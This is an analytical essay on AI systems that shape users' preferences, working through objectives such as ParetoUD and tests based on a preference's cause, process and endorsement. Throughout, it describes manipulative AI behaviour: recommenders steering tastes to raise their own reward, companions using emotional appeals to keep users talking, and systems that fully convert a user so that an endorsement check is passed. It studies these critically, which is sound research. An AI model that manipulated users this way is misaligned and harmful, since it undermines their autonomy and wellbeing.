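| Initial | The person at the start, for every step | Leaves him alone | Encourages him | Leaves her alone |
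| Natural-shift | The person as she would have been at each step under inaction | Leaves him alone | Encourages him | Leaves her alone |
| Constrained real-time | The person at each step, but the system may not alter how she develops | Leaves him alone | Leaves him alone | Leaves her alone |
| Myopic | The person now, for the next step only | Leaves him alone | Encourages him | Leaves her alone |
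| Privileged | One version that the developer selects | Depends on the version | Depends on the version | Depends on the version |
| ParetoUD | Every version the person could become, each compared with inaction | Leaves him alone | Leaves him alone | Leaves her alone |

These small examples prove that an objective can go wrong, but they don't show how often it would with real users.

Final scores give a system the most freedom to influence people, because earlier objections are ignored. In Derek's case, the assistant encourages him until the last step and then stops, apparently because he then becomes ambitious again and approves of the whole period. Initial scores can lead a system to trap people, as well as to push them away from what they wanted. A system that served the preferences Bob had as a conspiracy theorist would convert him back if he later changed his mind by chance.

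A system can also plan further ahead than its objective suggests. According to Carroll and colleagues, YouTube in 2016 ranked videos by how long it predicted a viewing session would last. Each choice looks myopic because the recommender picks the video with the highest prediction, but the length of a session depends on what the recommender shows later. The company trains each new version on sessions that the previous version guided. Carroll and colleagues show that, if the predictions are accurate enough, this repeated training converges on the policy that a system planning over the whole session would choose. They note that real predictions are imperfect and that users and content keep changing, so a real recommender may fall well short of this.

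Privileged scores would work well if the developer chose the right version of the person. Many people would choose the version of Bob who has not seen the videos, but they would disagree more about Diana. Even a well-chosen version may want something that changes the person for the worse, as the ambitious Derek does.

Real-time scores can even reward influence that every version of the person opposes. In another of Carroll and colleagues' examples, a person originally scores inaction at 5 and influence at 0. Once influenced, she scores inaction at 25 and influence at 20. Both versions of her prefer inaction. Over three steps, however, inaction earns 15 points, while influencing her twice and then stopping earns 0 + 20 + 25 = 45. The system keeps her in the influenced condition because she scores both actions higher there.

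### Why ParetoUD often permits only inaction

ParetoUD avoids this result by never adding one version's scores to another's. A policy $\pi$ must first be unambiguously desirable, which means that it does at least as well as inaction by the scores of every condition $\theta$ that the person could reach:

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi}\Big[\sum_t R_\theta(s_t,a_t,s_{t+1})\Big] \ \ge\ \mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\text{noop}}}\Big[\sum_t R_\theta(s_t,a_t,s_{t+1})\Big] \quad \text{for every } \theta$$

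Here $\pi_{\text{noop}}$ is the policy of doing nothing. The system must choose a Pareto efficient policy from those that pass, meaning that no other passing policy would be better for one version of the person without being worse for another. This objective allows the system to influence people, but only in ways that leave no version of the person worse off than doing nothing would.

Carroll and colleagues illustrate this with Taylor, who cannot decide whether to become a cook or a teacher. The system can persuade Taylor to do either, or do nothing and leave Taylor stuck. Taylor would come to prefer whichever career the system encouraged, but would still think either career better than remaining stuck, as the undecided Taylor already does. ParetoUD therefore permits the system to encourage either career and rules out inaction, though it gives no reason to choose one over the other.

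Agreement of this kind is rare in their examples. Tired Diana scores a nudge at -100 and inaction at 10, so her objection alone rules out nudging. Energised Diana scores a nudge 200 points higher than inaction, but this cannot outweigh the objection. She cannot rule out inaction either, because each option is compared with inaction, so inaction always passes. The rule therefore favours the status quo whenever two possible selves disagree about a change.

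This rule may limit a more powerful system more tightly. If a chatbot can change people in many ways, each person has many possible selves, and any one of them can veto a policy. Measurement errors tighten the limits further. Suppose a harmless policy affects 20 possible selves equally, and each estimate has a 5% chance of wrongly showing harm. If the errors are independent, the chance that at least one blocks the policy is 64%. The company would also have to estimate scores for selves that a particular user has never been. Carroll and colleagues suggest learning these scores from other people who are already in those conditions, which assumes that people in the same condition give the same scores and change in the same ways.

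Inaction is also hard to define for a feed, because a feed has to show something. In the clickbait example, Carroll and colleagues treat ordinary news as inaction, a choice they admit is somewhat arbitrary. If a company treated its existing feed as inaction, ParetoUD would protect whatever influence that feed already had.

### Acceptable help without a theory of the best help

Carroll and colleagues conclude that all eight objectives either risk undesirable influence or are too cautious to be practical, and that there may be no definitive way to say what is optimal when preferences change. Developers can restrict systems to giving help that no version of a person would object to, which risks favouring inaction, or they can decide which kinds of influence are acceptable and risk being wrong. More data would not remove this choice, because the problems arise even in examples where the developer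 knows every score and every way in which a person can change.

Carroll and colleagues remain cautiously optimistic, because people help one another without a theory of how to assist someone whose preferences may change. A good teacher can help a pupil without first working out how to weigh the pupil's present preferences against those of the adult the pupil may become. The researchers compare the problem to combining different people's preferences, where impossibility results have not stopped societies from making collective decisions. An assistant might similarly make trade-offs that people find acceptable, even if nobody can show that they are the best.

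This is a good reply to anyone who thinks developers must solve the theory before they build anything that influences people. It is a weaker argument for training a system on any of the eight objectives. A teacher can notice that a pupil is unhappy, ask why and change course, and the pupil has parents and friends who may object. Teachers also use information that the scores leave out. Most people who would treat Bob and Diana differently, even though the mathematics is identical, do so because of what the system is doing to each of them and what each would think of it.

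Carroll and colleagues suggest including some of this information by letting people score the change itself as well as the system's actions. Diana could then say, before she was tired, that she wanted the trainer to nudge her out of such moods, and Bob could say that he did not want videos to alter his beliefs in this way. The system would have a reason to treat them differently, even though their scores for its actions were identical.

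## Judging a shaped preference by its cause and process

Origin-based tests turn people's different reactions to Bob and Diana into a rule. Less extreme cases are harder for such tests to handle. Nina knew little about jazz until a music feed began adding it to her playlists, and now, a few months later, she loves it. Omar talked to an AI assistant about his personal life every day for a month, as some people did in Shi and colleagues' 28-day study, and would now rather confide in it than in a friend.

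### Whether the person would have had the preference anyway

Under the cause test, a preference counts only if the person would have it even if the system had not acted. Nina's and Omar's preferences both fail, because without the feed she would still be listening to pop, and without the assistant he would still ring his friend.

The cause test also discounts many preferences that people are glad to have learned. In *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems*, Carroll, Chan and colleagues (2023) give the example of a program that chooses the order of maths exercises. The program would be useless if it did not influence its pupils, and some people would ask for that influence. If a pupil comes to enjoy algebra through the program, the test discounts her enjoyment along with Bob's taste for conspiracy videos. Kanwal and Tran point out that schools deliberately try to develop fairness and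 tolerance, and that public health campaigns try to change people's wish to smoke. Applied consistently, the cause test would also discount a former smoker's wish to stay off cigarettes if a campaign had produced it.

The test can also miss influence that keeps a preference in place. Suppose Nina liked only pop when she joined at 16 and would have moved on to jazz by 20, but the feed played her only pop. In their 2024 paper on changing reward functions, Carroll and colleagues call this lock-in, meaning that a system has "unnaturally kept" someone as she was. A developer who compares Nina at 20 with Nina at 16 finds no change and lets the preference count. Comparing her preference at 20 with an estimate of what she would have liked without the feed would reveal the influence. Omar's case could be similar. If he already avoided his friends when upset, the assistant may only have stopped him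 from growing out of it.

Even the better baseline gives odd results when several systems would have had the same effect. If Nina had not used this feed, she might have used a competitor's, which would also have played her jazz. She would have acquired the taste anyway, so it passes the test. Each company can point to the other's feed, so neither has to discount the taste. A baseline without any music feeds would avoid this problem, but nobody knows what people would listen to without them. Carroll, Chan and colleagues list several other candidates, including random recommendations and newest posts first, and note that the choice involves value judgements.

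Every baseline also includes earlier influences. The philosopher John Christman writes in *Autonomy and Personal History* (1991) that "no person is self-made". Nina's love of pop came from the radio, her school friends and perhaps an earlier feed. The cause test treats it as her own because it came first, which favours whoever reached her earliest. For many new tastes, there may be little earlier preference to protect. According to research that Kanwal and Tran review, choosing something makes people value it more mainly when their initial preferences were weak or uncertain. Without the feed, Nina might have picked up some other taste just as accidentally.

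### Whether the change went through the person's own reasoning

A process test depends on how the preference changed. Under the strictest version, a preference counts only if the person reasoned her way to it. Nina's preference fails this test too, as would almost anyone's love of any kind of music, since people come to like music mostly by hearing it. Requiring reasoning also doesn't reliably rule out manipulation. Carroll, Chan and colleagues observe that someone who wants to keep you off a plane can tell you about real recent crashes. You would then be reasoning from true statements to a conclusion someone else chose for you.

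The researcher Nora Ammann proposes a less demanding standard in *Risks from causing illegitimate value change (performative predictors)*. She considers a change in a person's values illegitimate if they lack the ability to determine the change for themselves and correct its course, or if something significantly impedes that ability. Ammann thinks recommender systems often fail this standard because users play no meaningful part in the change, and because the order of recommendations and the pull of certain content make it harder for users to alter course.

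By this standard, Nina's case depends on details that are irrelevant to the cause test. If she looked up albums herself, and the feed played less jazz whenever she asked it to, she took part in the change and could have stopped it. If the feed kept playing jazz after she had skipped it thirty times, she had much less control. A company can measure this control by checking how much jazz people still get after asking for less.

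Omar could stop talking to the assistant whenever he liked, but a system can make stopping harder without preventing it. *When History Overrides Intent* (2026) cites research in which AI companions prolonged conversations by making emotional appeals as users said goodbye. An assistant that did this to Omar every evening would make him less likely to leave.

Being able to change course can't be essential in every case, though. A woman who enters a clinic to stop drinking may ask the staff to talk her out of leaving early. She has deliberately made it harder to change her mind, yet few people would call her new preference for sobriety illegitimate.

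Christman's account handles the clinic better, because it depends on what the person herself would have resisted. As Mele (1993) sets it out in *History and Personal Autonomy*, a person is autonomous with respect to a desire if it meets three conditions:

- She did not resist the desire's development when she paid attention to it, or would not have resisted if she had paid attention.
- Her lack of resistance did not result from anything that inhibits self-reflection.
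- Her reflection was at least minimally rational and free of self-deception.

The woman in the clinic passes, and Nina probably does too. If someone had shown her in the third week how the feed was introducing her to jazz, she would most likely have let it continue. Omar is harder to judge. If he had noticed in the second week that he was ringing his friend less often, he might have been alarmed, or relieved to stop burdening his friend. If loneliness or flattery kept him from thinking about it, his lack of resistance doesn't count.

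The condition about self-reflection is meant for cases like Bob's. A simpler test would accept any desire that the person still identifies with after learning where it came from. Christman objects that conditioning can be strong enough to produce this identification too. Bob, for example, might read a full log of the videos that converted him and feel grateful for all of them.

But applying this condition requires deciding what inhibits reflection. Hypnosis clearly does, but loneliness is harder to judge because lonely people can think clearly about whom they want to talk to. Elster had the same difficulty and could offer only a list of suspect processes. The system may also have affected the person who is reflecting. Brown (2025) argues in *Recommended Selves* that recommendation algorithms influence who people are, as well as what they do, by directing their attention.

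Mele points out that Christman's original conditions require a person to be rational only when reflecting on how the desire developed. If Omar thought carefully in March about confiding in the assistant but turned to it compulsively by June, his preference would still meet the conditions. According to Mele, Christman later said in correspondence that the person should also be minimally rational in the present.

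A company could estimate how many of its users fail the first of Christman's conditions. It could send a random half of new users a weekly summary of how their habits with the assistant were changing, and give everyone the same easy way to turn off personal conversations. If 20% of the users who got summaries turned them off and only 5% of the others did, then at least 15 in every 100 users without summaries kept personal conversations on when the summaries would have led them to turn them off. The company would not know which users these were, and the estimate would miss anyone who was unable to think clearly about the summaries.

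Researchers can also look for signs of a bad process in conversations. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) sets out a scheme for classifying real chats. One category covers cases where the AI distorts a user's sense of right and wrong, for instance by giving confident moral verdicts that the user adopts without thinking critically about them. Another covers directive advice that bypasses the user's own judgement. A user who accepts a verdict at once may still spend the next day thinking it over, which the transcript wouldn't show. The scheme would probably miss Omar's preference, because it grew over a month and may not appear in any single message.

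### Marks of manipulation

Carroll, Chan and colleagues approach the process from the system's side. They reviewed existing definitions of manipulation and found that these rely on four characteristics, each of which causes trouble:

| Mark | When it is present | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Incentive | Influencing people raises the system's reward in training | A system may never act on it, and may manipulate without it by imitating its training data |
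| Intent | The system behaves as if it were planning how its influence will serve an objective | Researchers have no agreed way to measure it |
| Covertness | The person is unaware of how the system is trying to change her | It is unclear how much she would have to know |
| Harm | The person would have been better off on balance without the influence | People disagree about what is better, and the answer depends on a baseline |

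Intent in this sense does not require anything like a human mind. One sign of it would be a system adapting when circumstances change so that it keeps its influence. If engineers removed jazz from Nina's home page and the feed started adding it to her workout playlists instead, its behaviour would look planned. Without intent in the definition, accidents would count as manipulation. Recommenders sometimes show items at random to test how users respond, which may be how Nina got her first jazz track.

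Many definitions of manipulation treat covertness as central. Carroll, Chan and colleagues call influence persuasion if the person knows about it and agrees to it, and coercion if she knows about it but does not agree. *Strengthening the EU AI Act* (2023) accepts covertness as a good proxy for manipulation but warns that relying on it can backfire. One reason is that a company could post a notice and still influence people, since warnings did not stop biased writing assistants from shifting people's opinions. Covertness is also too common to single out the bad cases, since hardly anyone who uses a music feed understands how it works. Asking users if a system influenced them doesn't settle whether it did, because the question itself may prompt them to say yes.

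Whether a preference harms the person matters most to them, but it has little to do with how the preference arose. If confiding in the assistant leaves Omar isolated and badly advised, his preference for it is worrying even if he developed it without encouragement. If confiding does him good, a clumsy or secretive process that shaped the preference might justify a complaint against the company, but it would be a strange reason to stop him from confiding.

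### Whether the change made the system's goal easier to reach

Under the system's-interest test, a preference is suspect if it arose because it made the system's own goal easier to reach. Recent definitions of manipulation are similar. *Responsible Personalisation* (2026), which discusses robots that adapt to their users, makes manipulation depend on whose interests the influence serves, so detecting influence is not enough to establish manipulation. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026) adds covertness, defining AI manipulation as covertly steering someone towards an objective that is hidden from them.

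The word "because" in the test matters. A piano teacher also gains when a pupil comes to love Schubert and books another year of lessons, but a good teacher would have taught the same pieces for a fixed salary. For a feed, the equivalent question is whether it would have made the same recommendations if changing users' tastes had brought it no benefit. Kasirzadeh and Evans used this comparison to define when a recommender exploits user tampering.

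A company could make the comparison by training a second feed with a path-specific objective, which ignores reward that comes through changed preferences. Suppose 12% of new listeners take to jazz with the ordinary feed and 11% with the second. Then hardly any of the shift towards jazz depends on the reward the system gets from changing preferences, and Nina's taste is probably a side effect of ordinary recommending. If only 3% take to jazz with the second feed, most of the shift happens because it increases the system's reward, perhaps because jazz fans skip fewer tracks.

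If a system shapes preferences to be easy to satisfy, that gives a reason to doubt them beyond the fact that the system caused them. Normally, when someone comes to want something, that is some evidence that it is good for her, because people try things and drop many of those that disappoint them. Suppose half of the tastes Nina might acquire would be good for her. Left to herself, she would keep 8 in 10 of the good ones and 2 in 10 of the bad ones, so 80% of the tastes she ended up with would be good. If a system instead gave her whichever tastes were easiest to satisfy, and succeeded equally often with good and bad ones, only 50% would be good. If it succeeded with 3 in 10 of the good ones and 6 in 10 of the bad ones, 33% would be good.

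A friend who plays Nina jazz is a cause of her taste, as the feed is. But the friend picks records she thinks Nina will enjoy, so her influence doesn't weaken the link between what Nina wants and what is good for her. Selecting tastes because they are easy to satisfy does weaken that link, unless those tastes also happen to be good for her.

A defender of the feed can reply that it earns nothing unless Nina listens, so it has to find music she enjoys. This is a fair point about jazz, because enjoying the music is most of what makes it good for her. It is less convincing in Omar's case. People in Kirk and colleagues' month-long trial became sadder about losing their assistants but showed no detectable benefit to their psychological or social health, so a system could gain from that kind of attachment without doing Omar any good.

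The argument also assumes that preferences count because they are evidence of what is good for people. Someone who thinks a preference counts simply because a person has it can accept the arithmetic and still give Omar's preference full weight.

The system's-interest test catches some lock-in that the cause test misses. Ammann imagines an assistant that improves its predictions by narrowing someone's tastes until she always asks for a burger and fries. She liked burgers before, so a comparison with her starting preferences might reveal little, but the assistant has gained from the loss of her other tastes, even if it meant no harm.

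In a comment on Ammann's essay, a researcher who helped develop the penalty on preference shifts disputes that systems generally push people to become more predictable. Some could gain more from users whose tastes keep changing, as long as those tastes are rewarding to serve. The researcher adds that most recommenders simply pick the item most likely to get a response now, so if everyone's tastes become more alike, that is usually an accident. Ammann replies that this depends on what counts as part of the optimiser. The model that talks to Omar may have no objective beyond its next answer, but a company that keeps whichever version brings people back is selecting for attachment over a longer period. Krueger and colleagues' simulation supports Ammann, since repeatedly copying the most successful recommenders increased the shift in users' interests. Anyone applying the test therefore has to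 say whose goal is at issue, and should include the company's.

The philosopher Bernard Williams proposed a similar rule for governments. As Aytac (2021) explains in *Political Realism and Epistemic Constraints*, Williams held that people's acceptance of a justification for power does not count if the coercive power being justified produced that acceptance. A state that indoctrinates its citizens and then cites their support is arguing in a circle. Galbraith's objection to producers who create wants has the same form, and it applies to recommenders too. *Like It or Not* (Khosrowi and Beck, 2026) argues that the usual justification for recommenders, that they satisfy people's preferences, is severely flawed in any case.

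Aytac objects that Williams's rule condemns too much. Some people support a state because its treatment of others has become part of their own identity. The state's power produced their support as a by-product, without coercing them. Aytac would therefore limit the rule to cases of domination. The system's-interest test already has a similar limit, because it applies only to shifts that the system gained from. The parallel with government is imperfect, since a state can force people to attend its schools, while Nina can cancel her subscription.

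That limit also means the test can miss harmful changes. An assistant that encourages Derek to become a poet gains nothing from his later loathing of poetry, so the test does not flag a change that ruins his life. The comment on Ammann's essay argues more generally that even a wholly benevolent company would have to decide which changes are legitimate.

### Why causal structure cannot settle the matter

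Carroll and colleagues (2024) argue that no rule of this kind can always give the right answer if it uses only the mathematical structure of a case. Changing only the labels turns Bob's case into Diana's. "Natural" becomes "tired", "influenced" becomes "energised", and showing Bob a conspiracy video becomes nudging Diana to exercise. Every probability and score stays the same, so a rule that uses only these must recommend the same behaviour in both cases. If the right thing is to leave Bob alone and nudge Diana, the rule is wrong about one of them.

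The cause test therefore has to reject both new preferences. A system that maximises real-time reward gains as much from changing Diana as from changing Bob, so the system's-interest test counts equally against both. The process test can distinguish the two cases only if it uses facts that the model leaves out, such as whether Diana can tell the trainer to stop.

Someone who cares a great deal about autonomy may object that the right answers don't differ, because a tired woman's "no" is final and the trainer should leave her alone too. But this view also rules out a trainer that Diana hired because she tends to refuse when she is tired.

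A more serious objection is that the model is incomplete. If Diana's reasons for hiring the trainer matter, developers should include them, and the two cases would no longer be identical. Carroll and colleagues accept that their result depends partly on what the model omits, but reply that nobody can put everything relevant into a model or get people to express it all as scores. Real systems may well therefore learn the same numbers for cases that call for opposite treatment. A designer can choose the right rule by hand in a small example, but a social media feed affects people's hobbies, travel plans and politics at once and needs one rule that works for all of them.

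The argument is convincing when a feed has only a record of actions and responses, as is usually the case. It does not prove that a fuller account of how a preference changed would also fail to separate Diana from Bob. Still, the facts that most naturally separate them are that exercise is good for Diana, that the videos mislead Bob, and perhaps that Diana would approve of the nudge on a calmer day. None of these facts concerns what caused the new preference.

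### Origin as a warning sign

A test that can't be used to decide which preferences should count may still help people choose which to investigate. Suppose a company's systems have shaped 1,000 preferences, of which 200 are objectionable by some standard that takes a long inquiry to apply. The system's-interest test flags 160 of those 200, along with 240 of the 800 harmless ones. Of the flagged preferences, 40% are objectionable, compared with about 7% of the rest. But a company that discounted every flagged preference would wrongly discount the 240 harmless ones.

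The flag could also determine who has to justify a shift. If a shift made a company's goal easier to reach, the company could be required to show that the shift is acceptable before it trains on the new preferences or reports them as a success. This burden is fair because the company holds the logs, can run the experiments and profits if people believe it. Nina should not have to prove that she really loves jazz before the feed will play it. Until the company has justified the shift, it can keep playing her jazz without counting her extra listening as an improvement.

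A burden of proof is reasonable only if someone can meet it. If the company had to prove that its system did not cause Omar's preference, it would always fail, because experiments give only a range of probabilities for an individual. The requirement would then amount to the blunt cause test and discourage good tutors as much as manipulative feeds. The company should instead have to produce evidence about groups. This would be fairly easy for the maths program, since its pupils asked to learn and an independent exam can show whether they did.

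The company could show that the shift towards confiding in AI also occurs with an assistant trained to gain nothing from it, that users who want to cut back can easily do so, and that people who confide in the assistant do not become more isolated. But this evidence would not show whether Omar objects to what the month did to him or is glad of it.

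## Judging a shaped preference by whether the person endorses it

Under an endorsement test, a shaped preference counts if the person approves of having it, however it arose. The simplest way to find out whether Omar approves is to ask him. If he is glad that he now confides in an assistant, his preference counts in full, even though a month of daily conversations produced it. If he wishes he still rang his friend, it counts for less, even if the assistant did nothing wrong.

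Some philosophers define self-government similarly. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Personal Autonomy* (2002) explains, they hold that people govern themselves when their motives fit their own point of view, such as their desires about which desires should move them. On this view, it doesn't matter where that point of view came from or what it contains. An addict governs herself if she has no objection to her addiction, but not if she would rather resist her craving.

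### Why a baseline cannot show which changes are welcome

In *Solutions to preference manipulation in recommender systems require knowledge of meta-preferences*, Ashton and Franklin apply this idea to recommenders. Comparing two people whose preferences changed in the same way illustrates their argument. Nina's flatmate used the same feed, heard the same tracks and came to love jazz just as much, but she plays in a folk band, wanted to keep listening to folk, and resents the change. A penalty on preference shifts treats the two women alike because both moved equally far from any baseline. A system that serves the tastes they would have had without the feed also treats them alike, because it ignores the new taste of both. A more accurate baseline would not help, since the women differ only in what they think of the change.

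These methods also overlook people who want to change their preferences but haven't. One of the two researchers dislikes mushrooms but would like to like them, so as not to miss out on the dishes. A system with no incentive to change anyone's tastes has no incentive to help with this. Ashton and Franklin count it as a failure if a recommender traps someone in a preference she wants to lose.

They distinguish three kinds of meta-preference, which need not agree. A person can dislike a taste she has, such as when she enjoys a film but wishes she didn't. She can have a view about her future tastes, and she may want to keep a guilty pleasure. She can also care about how her tastes change. Omar might be embarrassed to confide in a machine, want to continue anyway, and object that the assistant flattered him into it. A company that asked only "Are you happy with this?" would miss most of that.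 His objection to the flattery gives him a complaint against the company, but it doesn't mean he wants to lose the preference.

The argument shows that developers need to know what people think of a change, but not that approval is enough to make the change acceptable, since Bob approves of having become a conspiracy theorist.

### Four times to ask

The answer can depend on when the company asks:

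| Time of asking | Advantage | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Before exposure | This system has not yet shaped the answer | The person has to judge a preference she has never had |
| During exposure | She can still stop the change | She may answer from a passing mood |
| After a delay | She has seen some of the consequences | Her standards may have changed too |
| After disclosure | She knows what the system did | Someone has to choose what to tell her |

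Ashton and Franklin suggest that a recommender could predict how a recommendation would change a user and ask her permission first. They compare this to film classification, which warns viewers about a film's content. Asking before every track would be tiresome, and a single track rarely changes anyone. A music service could instead tell new users that 3 in 10 similar listeners come to prefer jazz within a year, and ask whether they would welcome that. This requires a good forecast, but Carroll and colleagues' forecasting network was least accurate for the simulated recommender that shifted preferences most.

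Even with a perfect forecast, Nina would answer without knowing what it is like to love jazz. Ashton and Franklin consider meta-preferences more stable than ordinary preferences, but they note that an experience such as chronic illness can change both.

Asking people during exposure lets them change course. But hunger and other bodily states change how people judge options, according to research that Kanwal and Tran review, and loneliness may do the same. If the assistant asks Omar late on a bad evening whether he is glad to have it, he will probably say yes. His answer on a Saturday morning would be a better guide to what he thinks on the whole.

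Ashton and Franklin propose showing users what the recommender has inferred about them, with examples from their history. A user who learns that the system has inferred that she likes 1970s musicals can say whether that is right. This would correct mistaken inferences, but Nina would confirm that she likes jazz. To judge the system's influence, she would need to know how often it played jazz before she asked for any, what it did when she skipped a track, and how many similar listeners took to jazz without it. Such disclosure may also have little effect, as happened with the warnings about biased writing assistants.

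### Second thoughts after two days

Gebreegziabher, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Stayin' Aligned Over Time*, tested what asking people to rate an AI's answers again after a delay adds to their first ratings. Eight people used a browser extension for two weeks. When they talked to ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini about topics such as travel, shopping or homework, the extension asked them to rate the answers on five-point scales. If they later opened an email on the same topic with similar wording, such as a booking confirmation, it showed them the original conversation and a summary of what they had done since, and asked them to rate the answers again.

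The extension recorded 182 conversations, and people rated 71 of them twice, on average 44 hours apart. Many ratings changed:

| Quality rated | Ratings that rose | Ratings that fell |
|---|---|---|
| Relevance | 18 | 36 |
| Trust | 8 | 32 |
| Clarity | 0 | 29 |
| Accuracy | 3 | 20 |
| Harmfulness | 15 | 0 |

Only the change in trust was statistically significant (p = 0.045). With five independent tests, there is about a 23% chance of getting at least one such result by luck. The p-value for clarity was 0.068 even though all 29 ratings that changed went down, so the researchers probably compared averages for each person, which leaves very little data. They also had no group that rated the same answers twice without acting on them. If most first ratings were near the top of the scale, chance alone would make more of them fall than rise.

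The reasons for the changes are clearer from the interviews than from the numbers. One participant told colleagues about a workplace policy with complete confidence because ChatGPT had described it, then learned from one of them that it had been repealed. Another followed a recipe that had looked useful and found parts of it confusing. Delay helped these participants because they learned something in the meantime.

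That makes the result less reassuring for shaped preferences. A bad recipe disappoints within hours, but it might take Omar years to notice that he has lost touch with his friend, and he might never connect this with the assistant. Gebreegziabher and colleagues also measured opinions of answers, not approval of a changed preference. The repeated surveys themselves affected one participant, who said they had made her more aware of how readily the model affirmed her.

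### When the system has shaped the final judge

Harman (2009), in *"I'll Be Glad I Did It" Reasoning*, examines a more basic problem with later approval. People often decide what to do by predicting that they will be glad they did it, as when someone stays in to write a paper instead of going to a film. Harman's clearest counterexample is a drug that leads people to make terrible choices while feeling happy with those choices and glad they took the drug. The reasoning can fail even when the later gladness is reasonable. A fourteen-year-old who has a child now will love that child and be glad she did not wait. But if she waits, she will probably be glad of that too, so she cannot choose between the two by predicting what she will be glad of.

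A company can check for this by randomly assigning people to a month of personal or non-personal conversations with an assistant, then asking both groups whether they are glad about how they now deal with their problems. If 85% of each group said yes, Omar's gladness would be almost no evidence that his month had been good for him.

Kanwal and Tran build later approval into their reflective endorsement constraint. They call this a meta-preference, though in their framework the term refers to a limit on the system. They write $\tau$ for everything that happens up to a final time $T$, and $\theta_T$ for the person's preferences at that time. A policy is admissible only if

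$$D_{\text{refl}}(\tau;\theta_T) \le \varepsilon_{\text{refl}}$$

$D_{\text{refl}}$ measures how dissatisfied the person is with what happened, judged by her final preferences. It is high if she would prefer some readily available alternative. $\varepsilon_{\text{refl}}$ is the amount of dissatisfaction the developer will tolerate.

A system that can shape $\theta_T$ can pass this test by producing a satisfied judge. Bob's case shows how. He scores each video at -100 before his conversion and +100 afterwards, and being left alone at 10 before and -100 afterwards. Let $D_{\text{refl}}$ be the number of points by which his final self would have preferred the best alternative:

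| What the system does over three steps | Bob's final condition | His score for what happened | His score for the best alternative | Dissatisfaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leaves him alone | Natural | 30 | 30 | 0 |
| Shows videos twice, then stops | Natural | -190 | 30 | 220 |
| Shows videos three times | Influenced | 300 | 300 | 0 |

A system that leaves Bob alone and one that fully converts him both pass, because Bob is never dissatisfied. Only the system that stops partway fails, because Bob recovers in time to object. The constraint therefore favours completing a conversion once it has started.

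Besides this constraint, Kanwal and Tran would forbid a system from increasing factual errors in the beliefs that affect people's preferences, which should rule out the conspiracy videos. Their limit on how far a system may shift preferences would rule out some other cases. But Omar could prefer the assistant without believing anything false, and a modest shift might stay within the limit. They mention that developers could require approval over a period instead of at a single time. This would help only if the period began before the system had changed the person's standards.

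### Brandt's test

A stricter version of the endorsement test checks whether a preference would persist once the person had fully considered the relevant facts. In *A Theory of the Good and the Right* (1979), Richard Brandt proposed to call a desire rational if it would survive "cognitive psychotherapy", and irrational if it would not. In *Brandt's Search for Rational Desires*, Sennett distinguishes this procedure from clinical therapies with similar names. The person repeatedly brings the relevant information to mind, as vividly as possible and at an appropriate time. Nobody may influence her through prestige, evaluative language, rewards, punishments or artificially induced feelings such as relaxation.

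For Omar, the relevant facts might include how often the assistant gave poor advice, how his friend feels about the silence, and how people fared in month-long trials of similar assistants. He would think about them on several occasions and see whether he still preferred to confide in the assistant.

Facts about the system's role are relevant to some preferences and not to others. How Nina discovered jazz makes no difference to how it sounds. But if developers trained Omar's assistant to win approval, its sympathy is weaker evidence that it understands him or that he is handling his problems well. Under Brandt's test, the origin of a preference is one of the facts that the person should consider, and it affects whether the preference counts only if knowing it would change what she wants.

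Omar probably doesn't have these facts. Piper notes in *Rationality and the Structure of the Self, Volume I* that Brandt calls a desire objectively rational if it draws on all the available relevant information, and subjectively rational if it draws on beliefs supported by the evidence the person has. The company may know that users who confide in the assistant see their friends less, while Omar knows only that he feels better. His preference could then be subjectively but not objectively rational, and the company could keep it that way by not telling him what it knows.

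The assistant is a poor choice to supply the missing facts. An assistant that answers warmly, praises Omar for reflecting and calms him down uses several influences that Brandt excludes. It could also select true facts that favour itself. Brandt requires repetition and vividness, which a feed is especially good at providing. Sennett objects that they are not purely rational influences either, and that Brandt gives no good reason to allow them while forbidding the rest. If the system that caused the desire carried out Brandt's procedure, the procedure could strengthen that desire.

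When an assistant with an interest in the outcome supplies the facts, the result can still be informative if it goes against that interest. Suppose half of the preferences under review are sound, meaning that they would survive a complete and fair account of the facts. An independent adviser gives an imperfect account, which 90% of the sound preferences and 20% of the others survive. A preference that survives is then 82% likely to be sound. The assistant slants its account in its own favour, so 95% of the sound preferences and 80% of the others survive. Surviving this account raises the chance that a preference is sound from 50% to only 54%. But a preference that does not survive it is 80% likely to be unsound.

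Another weakness of Brandt's test is that it favors systems with a strong hold on people. Some desires learned early and thoroughly persist despite any amount of information, and Brandt accepts that these count as rational. Sennett objects that the desires of a compulsive eater who knows the dangers, or of an alcoholic who keeps drinking after losing family, job and friends, would therefore pass the test. By the same reasoning, an unbreakable habit that a feed gives a child would be more likely to pass than a mild taste that a feed gives an adult.

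Sennett suggests dividing desires into three groups instead of two. Desires that learning the facts would weaken are irrational, those it would create or strengthen are rational, and those it would not change are neither. Nina's love of jazz probably belongs in the last group. That is no criticism of it, but she can't cite the fact that it survived as evidence in its favour. A company that used this division could not present a compulsion as an informed choice merely because learning the facts failed to remove it.

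### Approval that the system has also shaped

If a system can shape a person's preference, it can also shape her approval of it. One could ask whether she approves of her approval, but the system may have shaped that too, and so on without end. Ashton and Franklin concede that a recommender which had to respect people's meta-preferences could try to change those instead, though they leave open how easy this would be.

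*Disputing Autonomy* (2008) distinguishes two kinds of philosophical reply. Some, such as Harry Frankfurt's, rely on the structure of a person's attitudes, while others, such as Christman's and Mele's, rely on how the person reflects. Neither kind has clearly succeeded. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, people seem able to distance themselves from almost any attitude, so it is hard to find one that must be their own. It is also hard to say which kinds of reflection are a person's own without assuming the answer.

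The view that origins never matter therefore fails as a guide for developers, whatever its merits as an account of autonomy. Developers have to consider how the approval arose, even if they ignore how the preference arose. To learn whether its assistant served Omar well, a company needs only approval that this assistant did not produce, even if other influences shaped that approval. Unlike his mother's influence on his standards, the assistant's influence makes his answer circular. Developers can get such approval in three practical ways, each with limits.

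**Approval recorded beforehand.** Before his first conversation with the assistant, Omar could write that he would welcome its help with personal problems unless he began to see less of his friends. A condition like this is more useful than a plain yes or no because he cannot predict everything that will happen. This assistant cannot have influenced what he wrote, though other systems he has used may have. Advance approval can also be mistaken, as with Derek, who would have approved of becoming a poet but hated it when he did.

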